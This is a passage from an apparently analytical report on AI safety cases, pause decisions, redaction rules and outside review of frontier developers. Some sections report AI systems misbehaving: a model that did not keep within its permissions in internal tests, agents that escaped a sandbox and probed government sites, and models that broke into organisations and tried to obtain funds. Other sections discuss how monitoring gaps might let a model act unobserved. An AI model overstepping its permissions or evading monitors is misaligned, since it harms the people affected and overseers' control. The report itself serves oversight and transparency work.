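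When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, the company makes it generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case for that level adequate. This is the closest parallel to a nuclear operator waiting for its licence, except that the governance body belongs to the company that wants to release the model.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

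Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy's AI Safety Levels set out which safeguards each level of capability required. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers the condition on deployment the most important loss. He also regrets that Anthropic no longer commits to staying physically able to pause, because a company that hasn't prepared to stop may not seriously consider it.

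Anthropic has replaced the levels with a promise of analysis and arguments that make "a strong case for safety". It also keeps some internal checks on big advances in capability. The chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can each say no at some point. However, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to revise its risk report after realising that a model it uses internally calls for an update, so staff may already be using the model when the assessment appears.

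Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others trained and deployed models without strong mitigations, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It still promises to hold back if it is in the lead, and plans to at least match competitors that have strong safeguards.

Whether the argument works depends on what rivals are selling. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 80% of the uplift in the pathogen example, and the developer is considering waiting until they stop 95%. If nobody else sells an equally capable model, releasing now would add 36 expected deaths a year (180 × 0.2), and waiting would prevent them. If a rival already sells one without safeguards, attackers can use that instead. If half of them would choose the safer model were it available, waiting raises expected deaths from 108 a year (90 × 0.2 + 90) to 180.

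The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because one company's dangerous model adds to the risk from another's instead of replacing it. If two developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is nearly 2%, and it drops to 1% if either stops.

Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody waits. OpenAI has a similar exception, under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use it, OpenAI has to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI made the announcement and, to some extent, whether it met the other conditions. Under Anthropic's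 policy, the company itself judges whether it is in the lead.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if it wants the result enough. Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides whether the argument is good. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the new policy still pushes the company towards better mitigations and lets it try out practices that others could adopt. Mowshowitz thinks most of that pressure is gone, because under the old levels, Anthropic had to either do what it had promised, even when this became expensive, or admit that it hadn't.

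The old rule was not a reliable barrier either, because Anthropic judged its own models under that policy too and could rewrite the thresholds. But a company that breaks or rewrites a published rule must do so publicly, where employees, customers and journalists can object. Under a policy with no such rule, it can decide not to wait, and outsiders may not notice that it made a decision.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

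On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company also paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI was applying both the "cannot rule out" rule and its requirement for safeguards during development.

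On 18 August, OpenAI gave this preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face incident as its reasons for slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the slowdown as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI had paused deployment-oriented reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

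On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, but it still ended the wait two days later and began releasing the model to selected organisations. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The release therefore depended on two mitigations, the vetting of the testers and the refusals in the public version.

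OpenAI published the sequence of decisions and its verdict on the model. Readers also need dated test results for both mitigations to judge whether the wait ended for the right reason. The first release came six days after the largest run restarted and two days after the Critical verdict, so most of the testing must have happened earlier. Tests from early August would count as evidence only if they covered the controls and the model version that OpenAI released in September.

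OpenAI also planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days of the first release. A few days of use by selected customers is enough time to discover a broken classifier, but not to detect an attacker who is willing to take longer.

Astra's successor had to wait for a different reason. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An argument for releasing such a model would have relied on its alignment, which had failed the test. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a developer following the rule, since OpenAI tested the model before release and the failure stopped the release.

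The launch didn't take place, so no new evidence ended this wait in October. For any later release, OpenAI should publish the failed result next to the new one. In a hypothetical case, the model might have exceeded its permissions in 4% of tasks when OpenAI shelved it, and in 0.5% after further training. Readers would want to know whether the pass level had always been 1%, and whether OpenAI had trained the model on the tasks used in the second test. They would also need to know what happened to the shelved model. Shelving the public release deals with only part of the risk, because a model that exceeds its permissions is also a danger inside the company, where it may have access to code and infrastructure.

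### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and withdrew it the same month, after the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on it because of a vulnerability. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, notes that people disagree about how serious the vulnerability was. The model became available again on 1 July, after a new safeguard was accepted.

A new safeguard can justify ending a wait if it passed a test against the vulnerability that caused the withdrawal. A published account should describe the type of vulnerability without giving instructions for exploiting it. It should also state how many attempts testers made against the new safeguard, how many succeeded, what result counted as a pass, and who accepted the result. Without a description of the vulnerability, readers can't tell whether the withdrawal was an overreaction or the return was premature.

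LawAI criticizes the procedure, arguing that the government seems to have been caught by surprise and that officials improvised a heavy-handed response from powers not meant for frontier AI, with no due process for Anthropic. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the US government intervened twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. If officials can block a model without saying what condition it must meet, neither the developer nor the public knows what would end the wait, and lobbying might end it as easily as passing a test. LawAI wants legislation to fix this as soon as possible.

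### OpenAI's eleven-day halt

After the sandbox escape of 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The argument for training had relied on a mitigation that then failed in use.

OpenAI said at the time that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Outsiders can't check a condition like this, but OpenAI later published some of the evidence behind its decision, including the weaknesses its agents found when they attacked the sandbox. It also removed live internet access from frontier training.

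This is more informative than an announcement that OpenAI had improved security, but readers still need to know how many of the weaknesses it had repaired by 1 October and who approved the restart.

Even the end of the pause was unclear to some. InfoCom reports, citing TechCrunch, that TechCrunch asked OpenAI at the end of November whether the pause had ended. OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier and had published the length of the pause on 18 November. Developers should announce the end of a pause as prominently as its start.

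### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and says that doing so hurt its competitive position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, used that experience to argue for common rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human capabilities. The industry could raise the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

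A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The limits would apply even to an aligned model, because OpenAI thinks people could lose control of any system far beyond their understanding. According to A News, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it, and wants other leading developers to make the same commitment.

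At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, which OpenAI has found becomes harder as models improve. To decide when a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of N pieces, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

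where each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model gives four correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing each time among 2.8 equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, so a shared limit would be a minimum that nobody may go below without showing the required safeguards.

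A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and can often predict it from the amount of data and computing power. The developer could therefore stop before it finished building a dangerous model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who set out the idea in an essay of 22 November, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could keep perplexity just above the limit and make the model much more capable by other means, so the other evaluations would have to catch this.

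OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity changed over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. If someone could enforce them, shared limits would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because rivals would have to wait at the same point.

### Amodei's proposal for legislation

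A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan that gives this job to governments. In June he had suggested regulating frontier AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, with required technical testing (Amodei compared the models to aeroplanes). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into five principles for American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, summarise them as follows:

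1. Developers must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
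4. A much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before the developer uses it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's proposal but adds a regulator. The waiting period differs in that it applies whether or not anyone has found a problem. This makes it easy to enforce, since inspectors need to check only two dates. But it could run out while researchers are still investigating something worrying, so the power to extend it is important.

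Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, which would address LawAI's complaint about Fable 5. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still thinks governments should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

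Anthropic has started following parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and better protect the model files. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work and, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), plans to move more than 100 others. It will also trial waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

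In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The delay shows that Anthropic is still willing to wait alone in some circumstances, nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. But outsiders can't check whether progress is "unsatisfactory", or whether Anthropic has come to believe that it can't build AI safely, which is when Amodei says it would stop. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that point, or why it would then stop.

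Lifland's group has tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain, assuming that developers apply the waiting period to every improved model. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
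| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and makes up most of the lost time. A developer that reports a delay should therefore say which work continued. The delay may still be worthwhile if staff use the extra weeks to protect the model files, though the benefit would be more in security than in time.

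Lifland also objects to the fifth principle, and would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than pace development by safety cases. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge an argument. But regulators can't tell from a limit on computing power whether a particular model is safe to release, so they would still need safety cases for that decision.

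Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but worries that companies could game the risk assessments and audits. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a compliance framework for California's law separate from the policy it uses in practice. A company could do the same with a legally required safety case, writing one version to satisfy the regulator and using another to make decisions.

Other critics find the approach too weak. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, but Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) says that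 AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it.

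## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

California already requires large AI developers to publish some safety documents. New York's version of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states let developers cut passages before publication, so each developer has to decide what to withhold.

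### The accepted grounds for redaction

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of a redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same grounds and duties in almost the same words.

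The contents list of Anthropic's February risk report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]", from which readers can learn little about what was withheld or why. A label such as "Two pages on how we detect theft of the model files, withheld because they would show a thief what we don't detect" would explain both without helping the thief.

The duty to explain redactions covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. These are its safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. For large developers, the report includes summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither state requires a safety case, so a developer that publishes one voluntarily may be free to redact it without disclosing that it has done so.

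The ban on materially false or misleading statements is broader, because it applies to anything a developer states about catastrophic risk from its models. Suppose a developer publishes a 5% miss rate for its classifier but deletes its disclosure that a tenth of its traffic never reaches the classifier. The figure is true but arguably misleading. Both laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith, but a developer that deleted the disclosure can hardly claim it didn't know about the unchecked traffic.

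In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice give regulators a full report on each model. They publish a summary if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the assessment results and mitigations at a high level, but companies can remove anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to mark what they removed, and cuts are harder to notice in a summary than in a document where black bars cover the missing text.

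Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose that each one exists and aim to give a brief reason for it, though often a "very high-level" one. Its list of grounds is explicitly incomplete:

| Ground | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Public safety and national security | Not named separately | Information that someone could exploit to cause harm |
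| Security of the mitigations | The developer's cybersecurity | Anything that would make a mitigation less effective | Not named separately |
| Trade secrets | The developer's own | Sensitive commercial information | Intellectual property and other confidential business information |
| Privacy | Only where another law requires it | Not named | Personal privacy |
| Legal duties | Federal and state law | Not named | Law, and contracts with other companies |

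Anthropic counts contracts as legal duties, so it can create a ground for redaction by signing a confidentiality clause. It is less clear whether a developer can do this under SB 53. Martinez, a legal commentator, notes that the law protects only the developer's own trade secrets. A developer might argue that it must also redact a partner's secrets to comply with other laws, but nobody knows which justifications would be enough. A developer can avoid the problem by getting its partners' permission to publish before signing contracts with them.

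None of these grounds covers embarrassment or the fear of a lawsuit. A memo showing that managers rushed a safety test isn't a trade secret, even though publishing it might do the company a lot of damage.

### Commercial secrets

American law generally treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This can include knowledge of what doesn't work. A list of failed classifier designs might save a rival months, so the developer could have grounds to withhold it. But readers could also learn from it how hard the safety problem is.

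Lawfare examined four bills that would make developers publish their safety protocols. It accepted that developers need to redact some sensitive information, but warned that the bills might backfire because of how they treat trade secrets. This could happen if a company used trade secrecy as a legal justification for withholding passages that journalists and customers would otherwise have pressed it to publish.

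The best protection against excessive redaction in the two state laws is the requirement that redactions be "necessary". If a range or a summary would protect the secret just as well, the developer arguably didn't need to cut the whole passage. But nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a document that meets the law's requirements. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of that revenue.

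For its risk reports, Anthropic has set itself a stricter rule than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, weighing commercial secrecy against the public benefit of disclosure. Both laws let developers withhold a trade secret however much the public would gain from reading it. Anthropic's policy doesn't list this balance among its grounds for redaction, but the company does ask outside reviewers to judge whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance.

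Anthropic's rule for redacting text that could aid misuse has become looser, at least in its wording. Its 2025 pilot report withheld text that would "directly increase" the risk of misuse, and the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the word "directly". Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview dropped it. The change may have been ordinary editing, but publishing almost any detail about a safeguard indirectly increases the risk of misuse, so the new wording permits many more redactions.

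### What other industries must always disclose

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012, which covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, limits what operators can withhold from the public. Operators of the most hazardous sites write a safety report for the authorities, and members of the public can ask to see it. An operator may ask the authority to keep parts secret, for instance for public security or commercial confidentiality. If the authority agrees, the operator prepares an amended report, which must still include at least general information on the major-accident hazards and their potential effects on human health and the environment.

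An AI developer could adopt the same minimum by always publishing which catastrophes its model could contribute to and how many people each might kill. It can't adopt the approval step by itself, because under Seveso an authority holds the complete report and decides on the operator's request to withhold parts of it. In the United States, an AI developer decides on its own redactions, and possibly no official has read what it removed.

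Neighbours of a chemical plant can use published safety information to learn what the siren means and when to stay indoors, but there is no equivalent advice for everyone exposed to an engineered epidemic. A detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon may also help a reader make one, whereas disclosing that a plant stores chlorine doesn't give readers access to it.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to disclose significant residual risks in the documents that come with a device, even if they have judged those risks acceptable. For example, an insulin pump maker that could not rule out a blocked tube would tell patients that this can happen, so that they and their doctors can decide whether the pump is worth the risk. AI developers could likewise describe the remaining risk even after deciding that it is low enough.

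A patient benefits from the pump as well as bearing its risk, and can refuse it. Most people who could die in an AI-assisted attack can't refuse the risk, so telling a model's users about it isn't enough. The comparison works better for a firm deciding whether to build a product on the model. Unlike a warning to patients about blocked tubes, disclosure about a model can also increase the risk itself, because a classifier may fail more often once attackers know its weak points.

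### A test for each passage

Since an attacker may read the public version, the writer has to weigh what each passage gives to every kind of reader.

A writer deciding whether to withhold a passage can start by deleting it and rereading the argument to see which claims a reader can no longer check. The passage may support no claims, or it may be the only evidence for a claim on which much of the safety case depends.

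Next, the writer should say which attacker or rival would benefit from the information and what they would do with it. "This could help bad actors" is too vague to justify withholding something. Often the attacker or rival could find out anyway. For example, anyone with an account can learn which topics a model refuses to discuss, so withholding that list protects very little.

If withholding a detail would leave readers worse off but publishing it would help attackers, the writer can look for a substitute that keeps most of the value and removes most of the danger.

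A developer can publish a range instead of an exact number if both ends of the range lead to the same conclusion. In the earlier pathogen example, the safeguards covered 90% of the traffic. Suppose the developer's limit is 50 expected deaths a year. If it reports that between 1% and 10% of the uplift gets past the safeguards where they run, readers can calculate that the model adds between 20 and 34 expected deaths a year, which is below the limit. If it reports between 1% and 30%, the result is between 20 and 67, and readers can't tell whether the developer has kept to its limit.

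A summary is a good way to disclose attack methods. The developer can report that most successful attacks split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, a technique attackers already know, without publishing the wording that worked.

When even a summary would reveal too much, an outside reviewer can read the withheld passage and publish a conclusion. Readers need to know who the reviewer was, what they read and where they disagreed. In its reviews, METR tries to indicate which conclusions rest on nonpublic evidence. For the February report's section on automated research, that evidence included five passages missing from the public version.

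The writer also has to check the redactions together, because ten small ones may each be reasonable but leave a claim with no visible support. Anthropic's policy has a useful standard, which counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone who has only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Two harmless disclosures can also combine into a dangerous one. If a developer reports that one of its 14 routes has no classifier, and a notice to customers names the only route under repair, an attacker who reads both can work out which route to target.

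### Applying the test

| Passage | What readers lose without it | What an attacker or rival gains from it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | The link between the tests and a real harm | A choice of pathogen and a list of the difficult steps | The type of attacker, the harm and the assumed number of attempts |
| Test scores | Whether the model is close to a threshold | Little, because customers can test the model themselves | Exact scores next to the thresholds, without most of the questions |
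| Classifier miss rates | The size of the residual risk | A rough idea of how long to keep trying | The overall rate or a narrow range, and the rate for the worst topic without its name |
| Red-team effort | Whether "no jailbreak found" means anything | Nothing much from the hours, but a great deal from the methods | Hours, number and skill of testers, attempts and successes |
| Known failures | A reason to trust or doubt the other claims | A way in, until the developer closes it | Cause, dates, scale and repair, as soon as the way in is closed |
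| Monitoring coverage | Whether "no incidents" means that nothing happened or that nobody looked | Places to act unobserved | The share of activity monitored and the detection rate, without the names of unmonitored systems |
| Residual-risk estimate | The conclusion | Almost nothing | The estimate, its range and its inputs |
| Release decision | Who accepted the risk, and on what conditions | A rival may learn the launch plans, until the launch | Date, decision-makers, conditions and objections |

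An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests on nine topics and 41% on a tenth, its average over the ten is 5%. A table of rates by topic would show attackers which topic to target. If the developer instead publishes "5% on average, 41% on the worst topic", readers learn how uneven the protection is, but attackers still have to find the weak topic themselves.

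When the mitigation is monitoring, the attacker may be a model. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which can include their own published reports, so a future model could learn from a safety case which of its actions nobody checks. A developer can exclude the document from its own training data but can't ensure that other developers do the same.

Some mitigations work just as well when everybody knows about them. For example, OpenAI's monitoring system passes a random 5% of unflagged activity to a reviewing model. Publishing that figure doesn't weaken the monitoring, because neither a person nor a model can predict which activity will be selected. But a list of forbidden keywords is useless once attackers have read it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A developer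 can't always meet that standard, but if it has to keep every detail of a safeguard secret, the safeguard is probably weak.

The structure of the argument is also safe to publish, and it lets outsiders examine the argument in detail. Anthropic formalised its misalignment model in August, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis, works through it. The analysis skips the chapters on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic's models are less formal.

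### Evaluation results

A published score is of little use without some facts about the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list the facts to report in STREAM, a standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The table below applies STREAM's six headings to the earlier example of a test with 200 laboratory questions, using invented details.

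| What STREAM covers | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The questions test whether the model can explain why a laboratory procedure failed. Specialists said that a score of 80% would worry them, so we set our alert at 65%. Here is one harmless sample question. |
| Construction and grading | Twelve laboratory scientists wrote the questions. Two people graded each written answer and agreed on 93% of them. |
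| Elicitation | We tested the release version, a copy that we trained to try as hard as it could, and five copies that we retrained on biology. |
| The model's performance | 48% for the release version, 51% for the copy that tried hardest and 57% for the best retrained copy. |
| Comparison with people | Specialists scored 70%, and novices with a search engine scored 22%. |
| Interpretation | Every version is below the alert. If any had reached 65%, we would have treated the capability threshold as crossed. |

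This table lets readers check the safety margin without revealing any dangerous questions. With 200 questions, a score of 57% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 64%, so the best retrained copy's true score may be only a point below the alert threshold. A developer that published "48%, well below our threshold" would have hidden this without stating anything false.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could fill in every row for a test that provides no information about real attacks, though readers would then have enough detail to notice. The standard also doesn't cover safeguards. A similar entry for a safeguard such as a classifier would give its version, the routes it covers, how its blocking threshold affects harmless requests, the testers' skill and the result needed to pass.

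### Publishing failures

Descriptions of failures are the hardest parts of a safety case to publish, because the developer has the strongest reasons to hide them and attackers may have the most to gain from them. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone's software usually tell the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. A fixed period suits AI developers too, because it gives them time to fix the flaw but stops them from delaying publication indefinitely by saying they are still working on it.

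Anthropic's policy commits it to reporting noteworthy cases in which its practices differed, even temporarily, from those it had described. It therefore had to disclose in its August report that contractors had used its models for eleven months without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic gave the dates and volumes readers needed to judge the gap. But The Next Web, which considered this failure the most serious thing in the report, observed that it appeared in Section 4 and that most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating. A developer should list its known failures at the front of the document, where readers with limited time will find them.

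After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered. The test for individual passages separates them fairly well:

- Whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand. The answer could embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker.
- How one model tried to obtain funds, and how close it came. Anthropic could describe the attempt and leave out any technique that still works.
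- What prompts and reasoning preceded the breaches. Anthropic could publish extracts with names and working exploits removed.
- Which internal systems a compromised model could reach. This is a map for an intruder, so Anthropic could give the full answer to a reviewer and publish only the kinds of system involved.

### How much developers publish now

For most models there is nothing to redact, because the developer has published no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, the Indian Express reports. It counted only specific results tied to a named model, such as tests of jailbreak resistance or dangerous capabilities, and excluded general claims that a model was "safety-trained".

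| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

For 22 of the 31 models, the developer published the result only after people could use the model. Developers may have run other tests privately.

The percentages somewhat overstate the problem if many of the 857 releases were small or minor variants, for which a full safety report would be excessive. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It noted that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

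SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so the count can't be used to measure the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of their major launches. Models that stay inside a company are harder to learn about. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use, but these are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Axios could report on Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it.

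A developer that publishes its failures can easily look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing. Mowshowitz would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in Anthropic's August report, but not that the company would reveal all of them. His overall view of Anthropic improved moderately, but only on the presumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Marked redactions help because they show readers where something is missing. Seeing the gaps isn't always enough, as METR found when some of the evidence behind its view of the risk had to stay secret.

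### A specimen in two versions

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example has closed its unprotected route, so the safeguards now cover all traffic and the estimate has fallen from 26 expected deaths a year to 9. Here are four entries from its safety case. Square brackets mark details that appear only in the confidential version.

| Entry | Confidential version | Public version | What readers can still check |
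|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Small groups try to grow and release [pathogen]. Most fail at [step], where the model helps most. A government briefing put the number of attempts at 20 a year. | Small groups try to produce and release a dangerous pathogen. We assume 20 attempts a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 1% with the unprotected model. We withhold the pathogen and the critical step for public safety, and the source of the number for national security. | The inherent risk: 20 × 0.9% = 0.18 added successes a year. They can also substitute their own number of attempts. |
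| Safeguard test | Forty testers spent 30 hours each on [50 questions]. They got 5% as much help as the unprotected model gives. The best tester got 22%, using [method]. | Forty testers spent 1,200 hours trying to get answers to 50 dangerous questions. They got 5% as much help as the unprotected model gives, and the best tester got 22%. We withhold the questions and methods for public safety. | The result if every attacker matched the best tester: 180 × 0.22, or about 40 expected deaths a year instead of 9. |
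| Unprotected route | Requests through [reseller] carried [setting], which turned off the classifier from 3 February to 21 June. [Employee] found the error. | From 3 February to 21 June, a wrong setting let 10% of our traffic bypass the classifier. We have corrected it and now test all 14 routes daily. We withhold the reseller's name under a contract and an employee's name for privacy. | The cost of the error: 17.1 extra expected deaths a year for 138 days, or about 6.5. |
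| Residual risk | Nine expected deaths a year. [Specialist] thinks an attack with [pathogen] would kill 5,000 people, not 1,000. | The model adds a 0.9% yearly chance of an attack that kills about 1,000 people, or 9 expected deaths a year. The range is from less than one to about 150. We rate this "high", which we use for any yearly chance above one in 5,000 of an event with 50 or more deaths. One of our specialists expects 5,000 deaths per attack. | The arithmetic, whether the rating fits the scale, and the estimate with the specialist's figure, which is 45. |

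The redaction of the reseller's name is the most open to challenge, because a contract isn't one of the grounds for redaction in SB 53. If the developer uses this document to comply with that law, it needs either a reason the law allows or the reseller's consent to publish the name.

Readers can't check whether the developer chose a representative pathogen, or whether the 50 questions cover what an attacker would need to know. The developer could add a statement on both points from a named biologist who read the withheld passages. If she agrees with the choice of pathogen but thinks the questions leave out one important step, the developer can publish that opinion without naming the step.

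Even without her statement, readers can use the public entries to challenge the conclusion. If attackers were as good as the best tester and the specialist were right about the number of deaths, the model would add 198 expected deaths a year (0.18 × 0.22 × 5,000), nearly four times the developer's limit of 50.

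## Having outsiders check the case and correcting it later

Readers of the pathogen example can redo the developer's arithmetic, but they can't check what the developer removed from the public version. An outsider who has read the full text can tell them whether to trust the developer about the missing material. Even a case that passes this check goes out of date as models, attackers and safeguards change, so the developer also needs a way to correct it.

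### What a reviewer can vouch for

The easiest check for a reviewer is whether the redactions change the conclusion. She reads the public version and writes down her rating of the risk, then reads the full version and sees whether her rating changes. She should also report how confident she was each time, because redactions can hide how close the conclusion was even when they don't change it.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are consistent, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But two was the threshold, and only readers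 of the private version learned that Anthropic might already have passed it. METR, which read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

A reviewer can also confirm that the evidence exists. If a case cites 1,200 hours of red-teaming, she can ask for the timesheets and logs, recompute the results of a few randomly chosen testers, and check that the version number in the logs matches the one in the case.

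Reviewers will find it much harder to establish that the developer left out no contrary evidence. Suppose a developer ran eight rounds of red-teaming and the case describes only the three that found nothing. Every sentence in the case could still be true. To discover the other five rounds, the reviewer needs either a list of all the tests, perhaps from the contractors' invoices, or a conversation with someone who worked on them, who may not speak freely in front of a manager.

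Sometimes a company finds new evidence just by preparing records for outside reviewers. Anthropic found its fourth security breach while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### What the review should disclose

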